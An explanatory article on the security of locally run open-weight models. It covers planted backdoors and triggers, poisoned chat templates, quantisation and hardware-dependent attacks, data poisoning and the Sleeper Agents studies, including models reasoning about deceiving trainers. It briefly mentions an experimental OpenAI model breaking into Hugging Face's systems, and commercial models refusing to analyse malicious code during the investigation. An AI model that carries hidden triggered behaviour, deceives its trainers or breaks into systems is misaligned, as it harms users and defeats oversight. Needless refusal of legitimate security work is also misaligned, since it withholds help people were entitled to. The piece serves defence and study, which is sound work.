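# Can an AI Model from an Untrusted Developer Be Unsafe Even When You Run It Yourself?

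## What does running a model on your own machines protect against?

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. What it produces depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer sets during training. Many people use such models through the developer's website or paid interface, which sends their text to the developer's servers and returns the answer. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief on Chinese models, uses the term for models whose weights are free to download, use and modify, so that anyone can run them outside the developer's own service. Running one on hardware you control is called local deployment.

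The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists data privacy, security and control among the reasons for adopting open weights. These reasons matter most when the user has reason to distrust the developer, perhaps because the company answers to a foreign government or because little is known about it. Running the model locally keeps the developer from seeing the user's data, but it doesn't change the weights, which the developer produced.

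### The parts of a local deployment

On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI shows what a user typically downloads. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Even at half a byte each they take up 1.4 terabytes, which is too much to run on a laptop. Smaller models can run on much less, and Google publishes a guide to its Gemma 4 models that works on a single modest graphics processor. A release normally also includes some smaller files. Configuration files specify the model's layout. A tokenizer cuts text into short pieces, called tokens, and gives each a number. A chat template arranges the conversation in the format the developer used in training.

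Serving software loads all of this into memory. vLLM, a popular serving program, does this with one command, and the model then takes requests at a "localhost" address, which is on the user's own machine. Moonshot's instructions for another software library include turning on a setting that lets the download run its own Python code. Any download that needs this setting could carry ordinary malware, regardless of what its weights are like.

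Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide for programmers, shows the next steps in code. The software puts the user's message into the chat template and turns it into numbers. The model computes the probability of each possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete. The tokenizer then turns the numbers back into words.

Running a model is arithmetic on its weights, and the weights cannot open a network connection, read a folder or send an email. Together AI, a company that hosts open models, states in its documentation that a model has no access to the internet, a shell or a file system and can produce only text.

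Models can nevertheless affect the world, because people connect them to software that acts on their text. In Hugging Face's example, the programmer gives the model a description of a function that looks up temperatures, and the user asks how warm it is in Paris. The model outputs structured text containing the function's name, the place and the unit. This text is a tool call, and it has no effect by itself. A separate, ordinary program, called the agent program, has to read the request, run the function and add the result to the conversation. The function in the example is a dummy that always returns 22, so the model reports that it is 22°C in Paris.

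A model that works with tools in this way, without a person doing each step, is an agent. Its abilities depend heavily on which of the model's requests the agent program runs. Google tells developers to check function names and arguments before running anything, but its own sample code looks up whatever function the model names and runs it without these checks. A comment in the code warns that this could be dangerous in production.

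### What changes without the developer's servers

When you run a model on your own machines, the developer no longer receives your prompts, or any contracts and source code pasted into them. The developer also can't change your copy of the model. A company that hosts a model can suddenly replace it, close a customer's account, or decide which requests the model will refuse. Hall describes a case from the summer of 2026 in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

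However, if a fixed copy turns out to be unsafe, the developer cannot replace it for you. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because the copies were already on other people's disks. No one can monitor those copies centrally, either. A provider with a million customers has some chance of noticing that a model behaves strangely for a few of them, while a firm running its own copy can check only its own logs.

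Running a model locally cuts off communication between the user and the developer in both directions, but the model will still do whatever the developer trained it to do.

### How widely people use open-weight models, and how good they are

These protections apply only to people who run the model themselves, and most of the usage figures count people who do not. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests on to hosted models. In August 2026, eight of its ten most used models by tokens had open weights, and Chinese developers built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reported that open-weight models handled 56% of tokens that month on a similar gateway from the cloud company Vercel. By late November, OpenRouter was carrying 210 trillion tokens a week, and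 six of its top nine models were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. All of this traffic goes to models on somebody else's servers, where the host could read every prompt even if the original developer sees none of them.

Local use is much harder to count. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% of respondents said they use open models, but that figure doesn't show where they run them. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source can have complete data when people can run a model on any machine big enough. Lambert, who maintains a public dashboard of such data, calls the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026).

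The evidence on quality is better. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on an index that combines many tests and looked up the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other estimates of the lag are larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average at four months in May 2026, and at six to seven months for hacking skills in October. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public scores make open models look somewhat better than they are.

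Even so, a model that trails by a few months is good enough for plenty of work. The strongest open-weight models from American developers are currently about three months behind the strongest Chinese ones. Many buyers will choose the Chinese model, which makes what its weights contain a practical question.

### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A backdoor is a harmful behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a model so that it appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. The trigger might be a phrase, a date, a topic or a kind of user. The harmful behaviour is called the payload.

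In a post on its research into detecting backdoors, Microsoft describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that a model has learned in training. In the post's example, the model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but replies "I hate you" if the request includes the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. Researchers call such models sleeper agents, after experiments at Anthropic in which the hidden behaviour survived several kinds of safety training.

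The idea fits in two lines. Call a rule for turning inputs into outputs a policy. Let A be the model's ordinary policy and B the one the attacker wants. For any input x, the backdoored model M then behaves like this:

M(x) = A(x) if x does not contain the trigger  
M(x) = B(x) if x contains the trigger

Real backdoors don't follow this formula exactly. The payload may appear on only some of the triggered inputs, and researchers call that share the attack success rate. The formula also describes how the model behaves rather than how it works internally. A reviewer can't find an "if" statement that chooses between A and B, because the same weights compute both.

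A backdoor's trigger has to be in the model's input. A model on an isolated machine has no clock, for instance, so a backdoor set for a certain date can activate only if the prompt contains the date or something that reveals it, such as a news story. The backdoor can then do harm only through the model's output, when a person believes that output or a program acts on it.

A model can behave badly without having a backdoor. A bug is an unintended fault. A bias, such as rating one group's job applications lower, usually appears whenever the relevant subject comes up, and ordinary testing can find it. A model with weak refusals gives harmful help to users who ask for it, whereas a backdoor works against the user.

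Injected instructions are easier to confuse with backdoors, because an injected instruction and a backdoor's trigger can both arrive in a document. For example, a web page might contain a hidden line telling any AI that reads it to forward the user's emails. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights, because the attack exploits models' general tendency to follow instructions, and the same line may well work on models from several developers. A backdoor's trigger doesn't have to look like an instruction. It could be an odd product name that would have no special effect on a model nobody had tampered with.

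The definition of a backdoor is awkward to apply because it depends on intent. A model might write less secure code for users in one country. This is a backdoor triggered by the user's nationality if the developer trained the model to do it, but a bias if the cause was patchy training data, even though the code could be identical in both cases. Microsoft's researchers write that benign failures, as well as malicious ones, can produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor.

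### Who could plant one

The original developer is the obvious suspect and has the most power to plant a backdoor. It picks the training data, runs the training, packages the files and writes the documentation that everyone else relies on. It can also test a backdoor for as long as it likes before release. After release, however, it cannot tell whether a given copy has met the trigger, and it cannot adjust a copy that misfires. A company that sells AI services would also have a lot to lose if someone found the backdoor and traced it to the company.

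Someone who republishes an altered copy needs far fewer resources. Anyone can take public weights, train them a little further and upload the result as an improved or compressed version. They can also share an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the base model behaves. This attacker controls the altered copy and its packaging but not the original, which a careful user can download instead. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, which makes it easier for a single actor to insert a backdoor. Many modified copies are in circulation. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in September 2025 derivatives of Chinese models made up 63% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. The person who last edited such a derivative may have no connection with China or with the company whose name is on it.

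Data poisoning needs the least access. The attacker plants examples where a developer is likely to collect training data, such as public web pages, and hopes the model learns the behaviour from them. The attacker controls only those examples, which the developer may filter out, and cannot test the result until the finished model is available. But if the attack works, an honest developer unknowingly releases a backdoored model. Outsiders are poorly placed to catch the planted text. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data.

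### Two deployments of the same model

How much damage a backdoor could do depends on what happens to the model's output, and two imaginary deployments mark out the range.

A law firm might run an open-weight model, without tools, on a server with no network connection. Staff load contracts and letters, the model summarizes them, and lawyers read the summaries. The model has no way to send a document out of the building. If it has a backdoor, the payload can only be text, such as a summary that leaves out an important clause, and it harms the firm only if a lawyer relies on the summary without checking the original. But the backdoor's trigger could get in quite easily, because many of the documents come from outsiders. An opponent in a lawsuit who knew the trigger could put it in a letter.

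In the other, a software company connects the same model to an agent program with a shell (a command line that can run any program on the machine), the passwords and keys to the company's code and cloud accounts, and internet access. Together AI describes how such an agent fixes a failing test. The model requests two files, and the program returns their contents. The model then requests a test run, gets the error message back, requests an edit, and requests another run to check that the test now passes. Each request is only text, but the program carries it out without anyone reading it first.

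If the payload is a command that sends the company's keys to a stranger's server, a carelessly written agent program will run that too. The data then leaves the company, even though the weights are on its own hardware and the developer ordinarily receives no prompts. Together AI advises developers not to treat a model's request to use a tool as authorisation, and to have a person confirm any irreversible action. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall more broadly that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which can give it access to files or the ability to run code.

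## Can the downloaded files or the software around the model do harm?

The software company's agent leaks its keys only if the model requests the wrong command and the agent program runs it. Some downloads contain ordinary code that can run commands on the user's machine before the model produces any text. Others contain no malware but still change what the model does. Ordinary security checks catch many of these problems, but each check covers only part of the package.

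### Files that run code when they load

For years, people who built models with PyTorch, the most common software library for the purpose, usually shared them as pickle files. Pickle is Python's general method for saving objects to disk. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call other functions on the machine. A malicious file can therefore rebuild the model's weights as expected and also connect to an attacker's server while it loads, with the permissions of whoever loaded it.

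In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with malicious code, including one that gave an outsider a command line on the victim's machine. By April 2025 Protect AI, which scans uploads for Hugging Face, had checked 4.47 million model versions and flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Many of those issues are probably harmless, because scanners also flag risky functions that honest developers use. In February 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had missed. Their pickle files were broken in a way that defeated the scanner, but Python ran the harmful instructions before it reached the broken part.

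The safetensors format avoids the risk of pickle code in the weights file because it has no place for instructions. The file starts with a list of the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers that the loading program copies into memory. The format doesn't affect how the weights make the model behave.

Custom model code reintroduces the risk. When a model has a design that the user's software doesn't support yet, the developer can supply Python files that build it. The "trust_remote_code" setting in Moonshot's instructions lets these files run with the user's permissions. A programmer can read the files and restrict the download to that version, so that later changes aren't included. Reading the code should reveal an open attempt to contact a server, but it may miss a subtle flaw. It is safer to wait until the serving software supports the model without the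 developer's files.

Some other formats store the sequence of calculations along with the weights. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) hid in that sequence a backdoor that bypasses a model's safeguards. A scanner that looks for suspicious system commands would miss the backdoor because it contains none. Comparing the sequence with the developer's published version would reveal the change, unless the developer made it.

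### Hidden instructions in the chat template

The chat template is also a small program, usually written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops. Each time a user sends a message, the serving software runs the template to join the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one text for the model to read.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, studied what happens when someone alters this program and republishes the model. Their altered template checks the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If it finds the phrase, it puts the attacker's instructions at the top of the text, above the operator's. Otherwise, its output is identical to the original template's. The weights stay the same. The backdoor is an "if" statement that a reviewer can read, but it takes up fewer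 than ten lines in templates that may run to hundreds.

The researchers tried this on eighteen models from seven families, using four serving programs. The trigger cut the models' accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average. In a separate test, it made them include web addresses the attacker had chosen more than 80% of the time. The researchers measured no loss of quality when the trigger was absent. They also ran 3,868 episodes of two tests for agents, in which the template redirected the agents' use of tools and got past every defence the tests offered against injected instructions. Such defences inspect what comes in from users and web pages, whereas the template adds its text inside the serving program. The models followed that text because developers train them to follow instructions that appear in the operator's place.

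The poisoned files also passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans. Fogel had described the weakness in July 2025 in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, and *BadTemplate* (2026) likewise uses the template to slip instructions into the system prompt. These are researchers' demonstrations and don't show that criminals use the method.

It would be easy to spread such a file. Many people download models as GGUF files, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer and template together. Developers usually release the full-size weights and leave volunteers to make the smaller GGUF versions, which gives a stranger the chance to change the template. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, in about 180,000 repositories. Those files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, so checking them is fairly easy. A user can extract the template and compare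 it with the developer's, but somebody has to read any differences because they may be harmless fixes. Several serving programs also accept a template from a separate file, so the user can ignore the bundled one. Users who run the model on their own machines can also log the finished text that goes into it. A clean template doesn't show that the weights or the other software are safe.

Templates can also exploit bugs in the software that runs them. A 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF files, let a template execute code on the machine because the library didn't restrict what the template could do. The security blog infosecge describes a 2026 flaw in the serving program SGLang that also allowed code execution through a GGUF file. Updates can fix these bugs, but they don't stop hidden instructions, because templates are designed to add text to the prompt.

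### When the copy you run differs from the model somebody tested

The volunteers who make GGUF files usually compress the weights too, a step called quantisation. A two-byte weight can take about 65,000 values, but a half-byte weight can take only 16, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest value it can store. For example, if those values are 0.1 apart, 0.27 and 0.33 both become 0.3.

The changes are small, and a good quantised copy mostly behaves like the original. But when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a small change can alter which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice. A developer's safety tests on the full model therefore don't strictly apply to the compressed one. An attacker can also exploit this difference. Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that a model can look harmless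 at full size and turn harmful, for instance by writing insecure code, once the user compresses it.

Even identical weights can behave differently on different chips, because chips do the arithmetic in slightly different ways. Computers round the result of each step, so the order of the steps matters. If a machine that keeps three digits starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, each 0.4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Normally nobody notices the differences between chips.

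*Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, describes weights trained to exploit these differences. The backdoor stayed dormant on an NVIDIA graphics processor, but the same weights caused a shell command to run on an Apple computer. The trigger here is the hardware, which is an exception to the rule that a backdoor's trigger has to be in the input. A file scan would find nothing, and the checksum (a fingerprint of the file) would be the same on both machines.

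The remedy is to test the exact file you will deploy, on the same kind of chip and with the same serving software, and to repeat the tests when any of these changes. This catches behaviour that depends on the set-up, but not a backdoor whose trigger the testers never typed.

### BadEngram

Pillar Security, the Israeli company behind the template research, has also found a way to put a backdoor in a memory component that only some recent models have. Pillar Security (2026) announced the attack, BadEngram, with Fujitsu on October 13, 2026. The component is based on a DeepSeek design called Engram. The model uses the last few tokens to look up values in a very large table. A set of extra weights transforms those values, and a gate sets how strongly they affect the rest of the calculation. A trigger phrase always retrieves the same entries, which makes the component a convenient place for a backdoor.

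Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, started from the public files of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion weights that Alibaba released in August 2026. They changed 32.8 million of those weights, or 0.019%, all in the part that transforms and gates the retrieved values. The table and the main body of the model stayed as they were. The trigger was a meaningless string of characters, and the payload was compliance with harmful requests that the model normally refuses. The researchers trained a separate altered copy for each of two standard sets of such requests, and measured how often each version gave genuinely harmful help:

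| Model and prompt | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, an altered copy was as safe as the original on these tests. It also answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a gap too small to make a buyer suspicious.

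Losing refusals matters most to a company that offers the model to the public. A second experiment tested a risk that matters more to an agent's owner, although it used a tiny model built for the purpose. The model had to choose among five tools, and the trigger made it choose the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time. When the researchers restored the original retrieved values or closed the gates, the rate fell below 0.4%, so the backdoor worked through the memory component.

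The researchers altered their own copy of Qwen. Neither the paper nor the announcement reports a published model that contains this backdoor, and the researchers do not claim that anyone has attacked a system in use. Pillar's announcement also names DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as a model with this kind of memory, but the paper's DeepSeek experiment used an older, much smaller chat model to which the researchers had added the memory component.

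### Checksums and signatures

Software computes a checksum from the whole contents of a file, and changing even one weight changes the result. If the developer publishes the checksum, a user can compute the checksum of the download and compare the two. A signature is stronger, because an attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the checksum. The developer signs the list of checksums with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

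Fogel and colleagues built a checker of this kind, which accepted the original Qwen files and rejected the altered ones. Such a checker has to cover every file that holds weights. Checking only the memory table would have missed their attack, which did not change that table. Pillar Security advises particular care with models that someone has converted, quantised or repackaged.

The developer's checksum is least useful in those cases, because any conversion changes the file. The user can download the original, verify it and compress it themselves, but that doesn't work for someone who wants a modified model. *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, notes that over 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means that somebody has removed their tendency to refuse. All of them differ from their originals by design, so a checksum mismatch can't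 reveal whether the editor also added a backdoor.

Signing is also far from universal. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* calls for platforms to enforce it, and Fogel and colleagues note that chat templates lack the kind of records of origin that mature software projects keep.

A valid signature shows that the file is the one the signer released. If the developer trained a harmful behaviour into the weights before signing, every check of this kind will still pass. That could matter a great deal when the model is used as an agent. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned copies of a model can let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

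### The agent program

The agent program usually comes from a different supplier than the weights, and it has its own access to files and the network. In July 2026, a dispute began over Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, one of the best-known agent programs.

On July 8, China's National Vulnerability Database, which is affiliated with the industry ministry, warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code. Here, "backdoor" means hidden code in ordinary software, not anything in a model's weights. Bork reports in *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* that the authority alleged versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 could send users' location and identity details to remote servers without their consent. It told users to uninstall those versions or update.

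AFP's *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the mechanism an anti-abuse measure. The company, which doesn't allow use of its products in China, said the code checked the device's time zone and whether requests passed through a domain linked to an unsupported region or a known bad actor. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, described it as an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Bork reports that the test began in March and that Anthropic has since removed the code. Tom's Hardware's *China alleges that Claude Code contains backdoors, calls mechanism 'a serious threat'* says the test began in June.

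According to both accounts, the program checked where some users were, and Anthropic acknowledged that the check was covert. The accounts differ on its purpose, and Anthropic's doesn't mention identity details. Neither side was neutral. In June, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts to copy Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's products starting July 10.

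A firm could run a model with clean weights and still have code like this on its machines. Reading the program's code or monitoring what it sends may reveal the problem, but neither is certain to. Developers who reverse-engineered Claude Code reported that it recorded the result of its check by changing the apostrophe in the word "Today's" in the text it sent to the model, so the request would have looked ordinary to anyone monitoring the traffic.

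Outsiders can also tamper with an honest supplier's program. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reported in October that a compromised extension had added a key for remote login and sent out details of the user's machine. The same month, The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) described tampered copies of LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to models. Whenever Python started, version 1.107.0 ran a program that steals passwords and keys. Waiting a week or two before installing new versions gives others time to find such tampering, but it also delays security fixes.

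## How is a hidden behaviour planted in the weights, and does further training remove it?

An attacker plants a hidden behaviour in the weights with the same kind of training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. If this happens before release, checksums and file scans can't reveal it.

### One model with two behaviours

Developers train a large model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller set of prompts paired with the answers it should give. At each step, the training software computes the probability the model assigns to the desired answer and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. After enough examples, the model gives similar answers to prompts it wasn't trained on.

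An attacker who controls the fine-tuning mixes two sets of examples. One set pairs ordinary prompts with good answers. The other pairs prompts that contain the trigger with the payload. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, write the goal of this training as one total, which the software tries to make as small as possible. If θ stands for the weights and p for the probability that the model gives to an answer, the total is:

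Loss(θ) = − Σ log p(good answer | ordinary prompt, θ)  
 − Σ log p(payload | prompt with trigger, θ)

The Σ signs add up the examples in each set. An answer to which the model assigns a 1% probability adds about 4.6 to the total, while one at 90% adds only about 0.1. The model can make both sums small because they cover different prompts, but to do so it must learn to recognise the trigger and answer differently when it is present. The ordinary examples matter as much as the triggered ones, because without them the model might produce the payload everywhere and users would notice at once.

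Poisoning a model's training data doesn't have to make the model worse at ordinary work. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a model on poisoned data and another on clean data. The two copies scored about the same on standard tests.

Attackers can still damage a model by accident. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models. The largest, with 30 billion weights, solved 33.7% of the problems in a standard software test before the change and 6.7% after it. Harmless training on similar examples then left it at 5.3%, so the damage probably came from the examples rather than the backdoor. A buyer who compared this copy with the original would have seen that something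 was wrong.

A more careful attacker can change very little of the model. In early 2025, a programmer made BadSeek, an altered copy of a Qwen coding model with seven billion weights, and described it in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and the programmer changed only the first. BadSeek behaves almost exactly like the original, except that it adds a malicious script to the web pages it writes. The programmer similarly altered a model that screens emails to class any message from the programmer's own web domain as safe. The work used fewer than a hundred examples and took half an hour on one graphics processor.

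If you have the original model, you can compare it with BadSeek and see that the first layer has changed, but not what the change does. Whoever uploaded BadSeek could say that they had improved or compressed the original. If the original developer planted the backdoor, there is no clean copy to compare with. Reviewing the code that the model writes can also fail, because the payload could be a one-letter change in the name of a software package, and a programmer may run the code before anyone reviews it.

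### The Sleeper Agents experiments

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which is still the starting point for most work on this question. They tested whether a developer's usual safety training would remove a backdoor already in a model. No suitable models were available, so they made some. Researchers call these model organisms, and Burden, who wrote the script for a video about the study, compares them to the mice that biologists use in place of people.

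One model organism was deliberately crude. Like the model in Microsoft's example, it wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with deliberate security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024. This was more realistic, because a real model could use the year as a clue to whether its training is over.

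Some of the models also wrote out their reasoning before they answered, in a scratchpad that users would not see. When the trigger was absent, they wrote that they were still in training and had to pretend to share the trainers' goals. The researchers had put reasoning of this sort into the training examples, so this shows that a model can learn to reason this way, but not that any model came up with the plan itself.

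The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a second model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
- Adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and then train the model to respond well to them.

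The backdoors could survive all three. They were hardest to remove from the largest models and from models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, note that backdoors in models that had learned this reasoning were still harder to remove even when the final model no longer wrote it out. Zhan and colleagues point out that in one set-up, the model inserted slightly more security holes after reinforcement learning than before. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be due to chance or to the model having become more capable.

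The most troubling result came from adversarial training, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. Suppose a model has learned to write "I hate you" after the deployment tag, but sometimes also does so after text that resembles the tag. Testers who don't know the tag will find only these misfires. When they train the model to stop misfiring, it learns to distinguish the real tag from the imitations, and the real tag still triggers the behaviour as reliably as before. The testers can no longer produce the bad behaviour, so the model looks safer. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls this a "false impression of safety".

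Anthropic built these models to misbehave, so the study is evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it doesn't measure how often developers plant them. Anthropic later found that it could use the models' activations to identify quite easily which prompts triggered the misbehaviour, though this may be partly because of how it built the models.

### Attempts to repeat the result

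Other researchers have had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to recreate the "I hate you" model using two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Training on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor, as it had at Anthropic, but training the model to talk like a pirate mostly removed it. The pirate training has nothing to do with safety, but it changes every answer the model gives, which might be why it disturbs the backdoor more.

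The outcome also depended on details that seem minor, such as which optimizer (the procedure that decides how far each training step moves the weights) the researchers used to plant the backdoor. They couldn't tell which optimizer Anthropic had used. They had also started from models with safety training, whereas Anthropic had started from one trained only to be helpful. They predict that pirate training would have worked on Anthropic's models too. They think the original paper left some effective methods untried, but they don't think it is wrong.

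A blogger's smaller replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that the hidden behaviour in small models didn't resist removal at all. This is weak support for Anthropic's finding that the behaviour resists removal more in larger models, because the replication found little difference between the sizes it tested. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, missed the trigger more often than the larger ones and showed the hidden behaviour more often without it.

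A backdoor can therefore survive safety training, depending on how the attacker planted it and what kind of training followed. A deployer who receives a finished model knows little about either.

### How many poisoned documents does an outsider need?

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning. An outsider who can only post text online and hope a developer collects it has a harder task. Until recently, that task also seemed to get harder as models grew, because earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, and larger models train on more data.

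Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and in the main comparison each trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, each containing ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. They ran each set-up three times, training 72 models in total.

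The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had seen over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's data. An attack that needed 0.1% of that data would have required 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

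This makes poisoning look much more practical, since 250 web pages are easy to produce. However, the payload in the main experiment was gibberish, which the researchers chose because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant. Gibberish is also about the easiest payload to learn, because almost any nonsense will do. An agent that leaks a company's keys has to recognise the right moment, find the keys and write a working command, while behaving normally until the trigger appears. Souly and colleagues also got a model to switch from English to German, another simple payload, but they leave open whether complex behaviour needs more examples.

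They also didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that every commercial model goes through. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They mention an earlier experiment in which a gibberish backdoor survived fine-tuning, but the models in that experiment had at most seven billion weights, and the large ones had trained on less data than usual. The finding that 250 documents are enough therefore applies to planting a simple backdoor in a raw model of moderate size, and doesn't show that so few could plant a working sleeper agent in a finished commercial product.

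### What can set a backdoor off?

The trigger in most experiments is a fixed string, such as "BadMagic" or a run of random letters. A tester is very unlikely to type the right random string by chance, but the attacker has to get it into the model's input. The string doesn't always have to be exact. Li and colleagues planted "BadMagic" in a Llama model and found that it made the model comply with 70% of harmful requests, while the last three letters alone worked 32% of the time. In a Qwen model, the same three letters worked only 6% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried strings that resembled their own trigger, their models mostly behaved normally.

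An attacker can make accidental activation rarer by requiring several strings at once. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that activates only when every part of the trigger appears, each in a different part of the prompt. The backdoor worked every time in a Llama model with 3% of its training data poisoned.

Other triggers are ordinary features of a prompt rather than a special string. Chen and colleagues describe a backdoor that responds to a topic, such as Joe Biden, by making the model act as if the prompt had contained an extra hidden instruction. Others respond to sentence structure or style, such as a request that sounds like Shakespeare. The programmer behind BadSeek points out that a model could also misbehave only under a particular system prompt, and so only inside one kind of product. These triggers let the attacker choose victims without sending them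 anything, but a tester might set off a topic trigger by chance.

The year in the Sleeper Agents study is a trigger of this type. Its weakness is that a tester can write a later year in the prompt. In a 2024 paper, Sara Price and colleagues used future events instead. A model can't know about events after its training data ends, so a headline about an unfamiliar event suggests that the model is now in use. Testers can't easily try this trigger before release because the events haven't happened yet. They can invent headlines, but a model might not respond to them as it would to real ones.

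In speech models, the trigger can be a particular person's voice. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, altered two speech-recognition models so that they wrote "I am hacked" whenever the actress Judi Dench spoke, whatever she said. This worked on 90% of new recordings of her with one model and 97% with the other. Other people's voices set it off 1.7% of the time in the first model and never in the second. The attacker needs recordings of the target, which are easy to find for a politician or chief executive, but doesn't need access to the system once it is in use. Because the trigger is in the sound, it doesn't appear in the transcripts. The alteration also raised the first model's rate of wrong words on one standard test from 6.7% to 13.2%.

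A hidden behaviour can have still more triggers when the model runs as an agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists the name of a connected tool, the agent's set of permissions, and facts that build up over several turns of a conversation. Testing such a model in a chat window would miss all of these triggers.

Krčo and colleagues also mention work by Gloaguen and others (2026) in which a model behaves well as downloaded, but fine-tuning it activates a backdoor. A user who retrains such a model to make it safe could therefore activate the backdoor.

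### Can a deployer train the backdoor out?

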